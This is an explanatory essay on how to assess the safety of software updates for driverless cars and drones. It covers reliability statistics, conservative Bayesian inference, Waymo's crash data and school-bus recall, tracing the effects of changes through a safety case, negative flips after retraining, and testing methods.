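Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Less serious events are more frequent, so they take fewer miles:

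| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

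The last row needs so many miles because the two rates being compared are similar. The human benchmark also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and better cars may lower it further. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

### A billion hours

The problem is harder for aircraft makers, because their usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. By the 3/p rule, testing a system against that target would take three billion hours. The target is reasonable given the size of fleets and how long they fly. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system at this level would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

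In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would average ten billion hours between failures, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see one. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

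Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a different route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after a thousand hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another thousand without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer could start with more optimistic beliefs, but to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, the observer would have to more or less believe that before testing began.

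Engineers also tried to learn more from testing by tracking a program's reliability as they repaired it. Each time the program failed, they recorded how long it had run, fixed the fault, and fitted a curve to predict the repaired program's reliability. These reliability growth models were an early way to use evidence from one version to assess the next. Littlewood and Strigini think the models can give accurate predictions for modest reliability targets. But faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

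Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a curve to the reliability aviation requires. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough for flight control, and the bug fixed in the last repair would take an average of 340,000 years to appear.

Most of these models also assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini object that in safety-critical software a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without a failure. In some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to make the program worse as better.

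### What the 3/p rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that p is the same on every trial. The test flights must therefore resemble the real ones, their outcomes must be independent, and the drone must not change.

Test flights are weaker evidence when their results are not independent. Suppose the maker flies all 300,000 tests over the same calm street, so that the drone effectively passes all of them or fails all of them. If a drone like this fails on one flight in 10,000 on average, it has a 99.99% chance of completing the whole series, and more flights over the same street will not lower that chance. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a cautious assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that failures come in clusters. The assessor's confidence rises as clean tests accumulate, peaks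 and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to suggest that the tests are too easy. This is a worst case, but it is a good reason to vary the tests as well as add more.

Salako and Zhao note that their model cannot represent software updates. An update violates the remaining assumption, because version 13 has its own p and the 300,000 flights were trials of version 12.

### Whether the old record still counts

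Makers often argue that a product is "proven in use" because it has worked well for years. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, IEC 61508 accepts such a record as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Under this rule, version 12's flights would not count as evidence for version 13, even if the only change were a corrected spelling mistake in a log file.

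Salako and colleagues think this can reasonably be called too harsh. They accept that a small change can ruin a system's reliability but say it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. Discarding it does the most harm where failures must be extremely rare, because evidence there is always scarce. Their objection is persuasive, but a regulator would need to know how much less relevant the record has become.

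Other rules are less strict but leave this question open. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that nobody seemed to have given these ideas a precise mathematical form, and tried to supply one.

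They used a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In an ordinary Bayesian assessment, the assessor starts with a prior, a distribution showing how likely each possible failure probability is before testing, and updates it with the test results. Few people can justify a full prior for one program, let alone two related ones. The conservative method requires only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the most pessimistic result.

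Suppose the old version's probability of failure on demand is known to be p_A, and the assessor has confidence c that the new version is no worse. The most pessimistic reading is that the new version is exactly as bad as the old one if it is "no worse", and fails on every demand if it is worse. The expected pfd of the new version is then

c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c.

If the old version of the controller that fires the drone's parachute fails once in a million demands, and the maker is 99% confident that the new version is at least as reliable, the new version's worst-case expected probability of failure on demand is 0.010001, or about 1%. That is about 10,000 times the old figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Halving the doubt would roughly halve the result, but making the old version ten times more reliable would hardly change it.

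A controller that fails every time would fail its first test, so even a little testing greatly reduces the worst case. By the formula of Littlewood and colleagues, 1,000 failure-free tests of the new version reduce it from 1% to 4.7 in a million, and 10,000 reduce it to 1.4 in a million. After 1,000 tests, the flaw that matters most is one that shows up about once in 1,000 demands, because it has a 37% chance of having gone undetected.

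But no amount of testing brings the worst case below one in a million, because a new version that is no worse than the old one may be exactly as bad. To go lower, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old version was much better than its stated figure. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old pfd is at most one in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst case is still one in 1,000. If the assessor also gives the old version a 50% chance of being perfect, the worst case drops to 37 in a million. That belief might be reasonable for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but it would be hard to defend for driving software with a history of recalls.

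### Where the confidence comes from

The result now depends on c. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified it, and they suggest using the history of similar changes. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula that can be used for this. With no prior knowledge, after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A maker would need 98 good updates in a row to reach 99%, which is more than eight years of monthly releases. The maker would also have to know that none of the 98 had made the drone less safe, and when failures are rare, checking each update takes a great deal of flying.

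Good intentions are a weak reason for a high c, as the A320's L104 software showed. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a new component can meet its specification more reliably than the old one and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. The same mathematics applies when unchanged software is used in a new setting, with c as the confidence that the new setting is no harder than the old one. They cite the reuse of Ariane 4 software on the Ariane 5 as a case where that confidence was misplaced.

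Littlewood and colleagues prove that using everything the maker believed about the old version as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the new version is certainly no worse.

For example, suppose the old version's pfd is either one in a million or one in 1,000, with both equally likely. The maker assumes the same for the new version and runs 5,000 clean tests. A version that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass them all only 0.7% of the time, so the maker nearly rules out that rate, and the expected pfd falls to about 8 in a million.

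But if the old version was the bad one, the update may have repaired it only partly, to one failure in 4,000. Such a version has a 29% chance of passing 5,000 tests. Copying the old distribution ignores this possibility. Allowing for it raises the expected pfd about sevenfold, to 57 in a million. The estimate rises even though the new version is at least as good as the old one in every case, because a partly repaired version is much harder to catch in testing.

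### How a perfect record can count against the next version

Salako and colleagues moved from average failure rates to confidence claims that a regulator might want, such as 95% confidence that a car kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles. In their example, a car has driven in one city without a death and then moves to another. The same formula applies if the car stays in the first city and its software changes, so "old" and "new" can refer to software versions instead of cities.

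The company has set itself a goal 100 times stricter than the limit, one death in 10 billion miles, and is 90% sure of having met it. Consider the new version alone first. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that it exactly meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is just over the limit. The odds that it is safe are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each clean mile raises the odds slightly, because a version at the limit is less likely to complete it. The required distance is

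n = ln(19/9)/(10⁻⁸ − 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 75.5 million miles.

The 3/p rule would require 300 million, so the company's prior confidence saves about three quarters of the driving.

Now add the old version. The company is 90% sure that it met the goal too, and 95% sure that the new version is no worse. It also accepts that no car can be safer than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because hardware can always fail catastrophically. Once the old version has driven at all, the most pessimistic prior consists of four cases:

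| Case | Probability | Old version: deaths per mile | New version: deaths per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both meet the goal | 85% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Both are just too dangerous | 5% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Old one hopeless, new one good | 5% | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Old one almost perfect, new one just too dangerous | 5% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

Using the formula of Salako and colleagues with these beliefs gives the distance that the new version must drive without a death:

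| Old version's miles without a death | Miles required of the new version |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion |

The old version's first clean mile slightly raises the requirement for the new version, because it rules out the possibility that the old version was hopeless, and with it one of the cases in which the new version was good. Over the next few hundred million miles, the old version's record makes it unlikely that both versions are too dangerous, and the requirement falls to less than a quarter of the original.

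After that, a longer death-free record for the old version lowers confidence in the new one. A version that exactly meets the goal would have only a 37% chance of driving 10 billion miles without a death, while an almost perfect one would be nearly certain to do so. The record therefore favours the case in which the old version was almost perfect, and in that case the new one is too dangerous.

This odd result arises because the company gave only one overall figure for its confidence in the update. Nothing in its stated beliefs prevents all the doubt from falling on the case where the old version was almost perfect, so the method puts it there. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would not normally support such a belief, and the objection is right. It is hard to see why a new version would be inadequate only when its predecessor was almost perfect, and why it would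 then miss the target only slightly.

An update may be less likely to improve on an exceptionally good version, because that version may owe part of its quality to luck and its successor has more room to be worse than better. A company could instead assume that the chance of an improvement is the same however good the old version was. If this held at every level of quality, the old version's clean miles would not change the company's confidence in the update. Salako and colleagues worked out a limited form of this assumption, which reduces the effect of very long clean records on that confidence but does not remove it.

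In practice, the middle of the table is the useful part. At a constant 4 million miles a week, a fleet would take 48 years to reach 10 billion miles. If an assessor ever found that a longer clean record required more testing, the sensible response would be to re-examine the stated beliefs before the cars drive again.

### Fleet mileage against release dates

Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, its cars would take about 69 weeks to drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles and about 19 weeks to drive 75.5 million. Waymo finished one fleet-wide update on 29 June 2026 and released another on 6 November, about 19 weeks later. The June version could therefore have reached 75.5 million miles only if Waymo released no other update in between.

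A version that lasts a month would drive about 17 million miles. If nobody died, the 3/p rule would show only that its death rate was below 17 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate. Mileage alone cannot show that such a short-lived version is as safe as a human driver in terms of deaths, even though today's fleets drive far more than the 1.3 million miles Google's cars had driven when Kalra and Paddock wrote. A company would also need evidence from earlier versions or evidence of another kind.

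More frequent types of crash can be judged over fewer miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's safety data. They had been in 357 fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 78 such crashes, compared with 435 for human drivers. In 17 million miles, or about a month of driving, a version of average quality would have about five and human drivers about 28. A month is therefore long enough to tell the version from a human driver, but hardly long enough to tell it from its predecessor, which is the comparison that matters during a release.

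### What Waymo's pooled record says about today's software

The 271 million miles are almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock called for, but no single version drove them all. The files that Waymo (2025) describes give miles by location from September 2020 onward, and the headline comparisons combine the miles from every version since then.

Waymo's past record is impressive. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, where human drivers would have had 58. That 95% reduction is too large to be explained by luck. Waymo also reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82%. These comparisons include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

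The choice of benchmark makes a large difference. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its areas have about 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles, while Kalra and Paddock's national figure was 77 reported injuries over the same distance. Part of the gap exists because city streets have more crashes per mile than freeways and many injuries go unreported.

For the current version, the weakness is in the averaging. If version i drove mᵢ miles with a crash rate of rᵢ, the pooled rate is

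R = Σ mᵢrᵢ / Σ mᵢ,

so a new version with few miles hardly affects it. Suppose a release wiped out the whole advantage over human drivers and Waymo used it for a month. It would cause about four serious crashes in 17 million miles, and the headline figure would slip from 95% fewer to 89% fewer. Most readers would still take that as a sign that the cars were very safe.

Comparing successive reports gives a better view of recent software. Waymo (2026) put the reduction in serious crashes at 94% over the 220 million miles driven by the end of March. The rounded figures are consistent with a total of three serious crashes in both March and June, which would mean none in the last 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 11 over that distance. By the 3/p rule, 50 million miles without a serious crash show a rate below 6 per 100 million, well under the human rate of about 21. This is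 good evidence about the software used that spring, though it may cover several versions.

But the flooded-road and freeway-construction incidents happened in that same quarter, so a crash count can look good even when the software has a defect serious enough for a recall.

Pooling can also hide differences between places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin accounts for only 8% of Waymo's miles to June 2026, so its results have little effect on the total. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in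 advance.

For someone assessing the next release, the pooled record is mainly evidence that Waymo's way of building and checking software has produced good results on average, which is a reason to set c fairly high. It is much weaker evidence about any particular version. The published data stop at the end of June 2026, a day after Waymo finished installing its freeway update, so they include very little driving by that version and none by the version released on 6 November.

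## Working out what an update has changed

How much of version 12's record carries over to version 13 depends on how confident the maker is that the update made nothing worse. Engineers can support that confidence by tracing which parts of the machine a change affects and repeating the tests that relied on those parts. This works fairly well for hand-written code and badly for retrained neural networks. A 2025 Waymo update shows that a change to one part of the software can make an unchanged part react dangerously.

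### Changes in code and changes in behaviour

A change in code is any difference between the two versions' files, including files that hold neural network weights. A change in behaviour is a difference in what the two versions do in the same situation. A regression is behaviour that was acceptable in the old version and is worse in the new one.

The size of a code change does not determine how much the system's behaviour changes. Suppose the delivery drone brakes if its distance to a person is < 3 metres, and a programmer accidentally types > instead. The drone now brakes when people are far away and flies on when they are close. Renaming every variable, however, may alter thousands of lines without changing how the drone flies.

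The amount of changed behaviour is also a poor guide to danger. Version 13 might fly every route half a metre higher without causing problems, or it might act differently on only one flight in 10,000 but hit a washing line each time it does.

An update can also expose an old mistake. Suppose the drone's landing code has always miscalculated on steep slopes, but the route planner never chose steep landing sites. If version 13 lets the planner choose them, the drone will start to crash, even though the landing code has not changed.

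### Waymo's school-bus release

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo produced a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, some cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its signals were still active, because the software calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Earlier releases already had the priority-vehicle features, but the behaviour appeared only with the new predictions.

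| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo produces the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such events find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
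| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo repaired the last car 56 days after the first known case. It knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first case. NHTSA began investigating in October after a media report about a Waymo car and a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

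Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo believed its updated cars did better than people. Waymo declined a request from Austin's schools to stop driving near them at pick-up and drop-off times. The human rate is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it can't show whether there was a regression, because a car may illegally pass buses less often than people do and still be worse than it was a month earlier.

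The hotfix changed the order of priority between two rules, so that staying stopped for a school bus with active signals should now come before getting out of another vehicle's way. This is more robust than going back to the old predictions, because it should work even when the software wrongly identifies the car as blocking the bus. But it deals with only one reason for passing a bus, and the hotfix also changed other behaviour around school buses, so it needed its own assessment.

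### After the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. Austin's school district counted 19 violations by late November 2025. Five came after Waymo's 5 November letter to the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the hotfix, since installation took until 17 November.

A case in January 2026 had a different cause. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether its signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The hotfix could not have prevented this, because it governed what a car should do once the signals were known to be active. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*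 reports a further incident in Austin on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

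The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and "most" is weak evidence without the counts, which NHTSA keeps confidential. The defective release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next seven months of school, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to about 2. Still, a complete fix would have prevented all the later incidents.

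Waymo's reply is also hard to interpret. A car gets a citation only if someone records and pursues the violation, and schools close for much of the summer. The number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, and the number they passed, would be much more informative.

### Tracing a change through the safety case

Change impact analysis is the work of finding out which parts of a system and its safety case a change affects. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, found that safety standards lacked guidance on keeping a safety case up to date. The analysis has four steps:

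1. List the change. Engineers record every altered file, setting and set of weights, and the reason for each.
2. Trace the dependencies. They follow the outputs of each altered part to every part that uses them, then to the parts that use those, and so on.
3. Mark the evidence. They find every test, proof or calculation in the safety case that relied on an affected part.
4. Decide what to redo. They repeat each marked item, replace it, or write down why it still holds.

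Suppose version 13 of the drone's software estimates the remaining battery charge in a new way. The route planner and the function that lands the drone when the battery is low both use this estimate, so their earlier test results may no longer hold. The parachute's test results still hold if it has its own battery and controller.

It is hard to know where to stop tracing the effects of an update. In a drone, a new estimate changes the route, which changes what the camera sees, which changes what the drone does next. Nearly everything in a moving machine eventually depends on everything else. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that analyses of these effects tend to be too pessimistic, and that updating safety cases is mostly manual, costly and error-prone.

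Jaradat's remedy is the safety contract, which records what a part guarantees and the assumptions the guarantee depends on. For example, the contract for the drone's motor controller might guarantee that it acts on a braking command within 50 milliseconds, assuming that it receives at most 100 commands a second. If version 13 sends 80 a second, the assumption holds, so the trace can stop there and the old tests of the controller are still valid. If it sends 200, engineers have to test the controller again. Jaradat also compares the contracts' thresholds with data from the system in operation after release.

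### Would the analysis have flagged the rule?

The recall report gives no account of how Waymo assessed the August release beforehand. But we can apply the four steps to what it reveals about the defect. The change was a new way of predicting what other road users intend. A safety case for the cars might have contained the following claims, which are invented for illustration:

| Claim | Does it depend on the predictions? |
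|---|---|
| The brakes stop the car within the required distance | No |
| The car recognises a school bus and its signals | No |
| The car stops for a school bus with active signals | Yes |
| The car stays stopped until the signals end | Yes, through the rule about priority vehicles |
| The car does not hold up buses and emergency vehicles | Yes |

A careful trace should therefore have reached the rule, because the car used predictions to decide whether it was blocking another vehicle. But almost every driving decision depends on predicting what others will do, so the trace would have listed the rule among hundreds of harmless entries, with nothing to distinguish it.

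The fourth claim is also easy to miss. An engineer who thinks staying stopped depends only on recognising the bus's signals would see no link to the predictions. The two are linked only because another rule could override the decision to stay stopped.

A contract might have helped if it limited how often the software could wrongly conclude that it was blocking a school bus with active signals. But someone would have had to think of that situation first, and anyone who did could have corrected the order of the two rules instead. So the analysis would probably have identified the rule without revealing the danger. Engineers would have had to run both versions through the same encounters with school buses and check how often each triggered the rule.

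### Why retraining defeats the tracing

In hand-written code, an engineer can often show that a change to the battery estimate does not affect the person detector. Retraining a neural network removes this separation, because every training example can affect every weight.

Even a model with one weight shows the effect. Suppose a model predicts y as w × x, and training chooses the w that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. With the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2), the best weight is 1, and the model gets both exactly right. Now add a third example, (3, 6). The best weight becomes

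w = (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×6)/(1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14 ≈ 1.64.

The model now predicts 1.64 and 3.29 for the two old examples instead of 1 and 2, so it has become worse at both, even though the examples have not changed.

A network with millions of weights often does better than this because it has much more capacity to fit new examples while still getting old ones right. But nobody can tell from the new images which old answers will change. If the maker adds 500 photographs of washing lines, the retrained drone may also respond differently to cyclists. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, make the same point about even small changes in training data, and add that current practice would therefore require a full new assessment and a new safety case after every retraining.

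When the maker retrains a neural network, dependency tracing gives a correct but useless result, because it marks every test of the network's output as suspect whether the maker added 500 training photographs or five million.

### Negative flips

Engineers cannot predict which answers an update will change, so they have to compare the old and new models on the same examples. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sorts the results into four groups: both models right, both wrong, positive flips and negative flips. A positive flip is an example that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, and a negative flip is the reverse.

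Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). It is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all examples, including those that the old model got wrong. The rates of the two kinds of flip are tied to average accuracy:

new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

Average accuracy therefore rises whenever positive flips outnumber negative ones, whatever the negative flips are. Suppose the drone's maker tests both versions on 10,000 images:

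| Object | Images | Old version right | New version right | Positive flips | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and buildings | 7,000 | 6,300 | 6,650 | 450 | 100 |
| People | 2,900 | 2,600 | 2,700 | 180 | 80 |
| Washing lines | 100 | 80 | 60 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,980 | 9,410 | 635 | 205 |

The update raises accuracy from 89.8% to 94.1%, but the drone now misses 40 of the 100 washing lines, twice as many as before. Anyone who saw only the accuracy figures would approve the update. They could not spot the problem from the overall negative flip rate of 2.05% either, because washing lines make up only 25 of the 205 negative flips. The maker has to count flips separately for each kind of object and give more weight to the dangerous ones.

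The regression is almost certainly real, even though the test included only 100 washing lines. If the two versions were equally good at detecting them, each flip would be as likely to be positive as negative, and the chance of at least 25 of the 30 flips being negative would be about one in 6,000. If the maker had found only five flips, four of them negative, the chance of at least four being negative would have been 19%, and the maker would have needed more images of washing lines to tell whether the regression was real.

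The two accuracy figures don't determine the negative flip rate. The new version gets 5.9% of the images wrong, so the rate could be anything from zero to 5.9%. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, it would be 0.898 × 0.059, or 5.3%. In practice, models tend to get the same images wrong, as Knight and Leveson's programmers found the same parts of their problem difficult. Shared mistakes make voting less effective, but they make updates safer, because more of the new model's mistakes are ones the old model already made.

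Retraining on the old and new data together leads to a high negative flip rate, according to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023). The paper instead proposes using weights between those of the old and new models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several other remedies. In distillation, the new model is trained to match both the labels and the old model's outputs. Developers can also combine several models, or keep the old model running and choose between the old and new models' answers for each input. Xie and colleagues set a limit, possibly zero, on the negative flip rate and approximate that limit during training with a distillation term.

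All of these methods have drawbacks. A model that imitates its predecessor too closely may copy its mistakes, and running two networks takes computing power that a small drone may not have. A limit of zero applies only to the examples that the developers checked, so the new version may still do worse on others.

An update can also make a model's correct answers less robust. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, in which the new model may still classify an image correctly but has lost the old model's resistance to small changes in it. An ordinary count of flips would miss the cases where the classification stays correct.

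Several actions may be equally safe in driving and flying, so testers can count flips in outcomes instead, such as whether the drone kept three metres away from a person. By that standard the school-bus release was a clear negative flip, since the new software drove on where the earlier software had stayed stopped.

### Transfer assurance

Picardi and colleagues, from the University of York group that developed AMLAS, want the work of reassessment to be proportionate to the change. They propose a three-stage approach called transfer assurance, named after transfer learning, in which developers keep part of a trained network fixed and retrain the rest.

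The first is initial development, in which engineers build the learned component and its safety case with AMLAS, then look through the case for assumptions that could stop being true. For each assumption, they design a monitor to detect changes that would undermine the argument. For example, if developers trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices, a monitor should raise an alert when it detects a child's voice.

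Monitors often have to detect errors without a correct answer to compare against. Picardi and colleagues suggest several ways to do this. A moisture sensor can detect when fog has become too thick for a road-sign detector. If a pedestrian suddenly vanishes from the video, they are probably still in the street. If a car detects a 30 mph sign while its satellite navigation places it on a British motorway, the detection is probably false. Frequent emergency stops can also show that something is wrong before there is an accident.

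One of their examples has a weakness. The safety case assumes that the machine meets a certain object once every ten hours, and the monitor counts how often the network reports one. Over 1,000 hours it should count about 100, so a count of 150 would be a good reason to investigate. But suppose the machine moves to a new district, where it meets these objects twice as often and the network recognises only half of them. The monitor would still count about 100 and miss the increased danger. To detect such a change, a monitor needs a source of information besides the component it checks.

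Change analysis, the second stage, begins when a monitor raises an alert or a developer wants to improve the model. Engineers work out which parts of the safety case the change affects and write a report explaining how they decided. They may not need to retrain the model. If the drone does badly in fog, the maker can ban flights in fog and narrow the safety case to match. If they do retrain, they should choose a method that keeps as much of the old evidence valid as possible. Picardi and colleagues do not expect to automate this assessment, which relies on human expertise and judgement.

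In the third stage, redevelopment, engineers retrain the model, repeat only the AMLAS activities that the change affects, and update the safety case and monitors. The new version then goes into service, and the second and third stages start again at the next alert.

The amount of old evidence that remains valid depends on which parts of the network the maker freezes. Suppose a drone's network has shared layers that process the image, followed by one branch that detects people and another that detects wires. If the maker retrains only the wire branch, the person branch runs the same calculation as before, so it gives the same answer for every image on the same chip. The old tests of person detection on stored images remain valid, and the maker can again trace what the change affects. The maker would still need to check the whole drone, because one that brakes more often for wires will see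 people from different positions.

Freezing most of a network helps much less when the network has only one output. Retraining the last layer might change only 1% of the weights, but reversing the signs of those weights could turn every "person" into "no person". The maker could keep its evidence about the images used to train the frozen layers, but would have to test the network's answers again. Separate branches also have a drawback, because the new wire images cannot improve the shared layers.

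Transfer assurance is still a proposal that Picardi and colleagues illustrate with examples but do not test on a real update, so there is no measurement of how much work it saves or how many regressions it would miss. They had no strategy yet for partially assuring a model that learns in steps, and no guidance on when to collect more data, label new categories or restrict the machine's use. Matching the retraining to the evidence is still a good idea, and the branched network shows that it can work in at least some cases.

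### Tools that mark outdated evidence

A program can do some of this bookkeeping. If each claim in a safety case has a tag linking it to its evidence, and each piece of evidence is a number or formula that the program can recheck, the program can find the claims that no longer hold.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework of this kind that would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after an update. Each claim would also have an estimate of the cost of replacing its evidence. Engineers would use this estimate and the claim's importance for safety to decide what to redo first. Software could rerun the cheaper proofs, and people would handle the claims that matter most for safety.

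They have built part of it, for an imagined robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down if the radiation passes one threshold, and stops and waits to be retrieved if it passes a higher one. A program called PRISM calculates the probabilities of different outcomes from a mathematical model of the robot. Whenever the properties to be checked or PRISM's results change, a plug-in rebuilds the matching part of the safety argument. Engineers still have to link the results of the other verification tool by hand, and they have so far only designed the step that sorts claims after an update.

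Such tools would save the most effort on systems like this robot, whose behaviour engineers can describe in a small model. After retraining a network, the maker could use a tool to mark all the affected tests as outdated within seconds, but would still have to repeat them.

A tool also follows only the links engineers have given it. If nobody had linked the software that predicts intentions to the claim that a car stays stopped for a school bus, the tool would have left that claim marked as valid after the August release. The January incident would be even harder to catch this way, because the claim also depended on a person in Michigan answering a question correctly, and a wrong answer does not change any files.

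## Testing a new version before and during its release

Once the maker of the delivery drone knows which evidence version 13 has made out of date, it has to replace that evidence. Much of this work is regression testing, which means running the new version through tests that the old one passed to check whether anything that used to work has broken. The maker starts with recorded and simulated flights, which cost little, then flies a few drones at a test site, and finally installs version 13 across the fleet a few drones at a time.

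### What a recording can test

Drones running version 12 have stored camera images, positions and commands from thousands of flights. Engineers can feed the same images to version 13 and compare its outputs with version 12's. This is open-loop testing, because version 13's decisions don't affect the next image. In closed-loop testing, version 13 flies a real or simulated drone, so its decisions affect what the camera sees next.

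Open-loop tests, which replay recorded images, suit perception much better than decisions. Whether a person is in an image doesn't depend on what the drone does next. But suppose a new version of a car's software steers 2 cm too far left in every frame. In a replay, each image comes from where the old version drove, so the error restarts from zero and looks harmless. On a road, at ten frames a second, the car could be a metre off course within five seconds. Good software would detect and correct the drift, but a network trained only on well-centred driving may not have learned to.

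*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as the first of four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop scores also often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing a parked van where the recorded driver waited behind it. They usually leave out the reactions of other road users and violations of traffic rules. Closed-loop results depend on details that a recording may not contain, such as how the simulator models the car's motion.

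*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that open-loop measures of a car's path do not predict how well it drives in closed loop, and that developers can easily game them. For example, a program that ignores the camera and keeps the same speed and direction will match a human driver much of the time.

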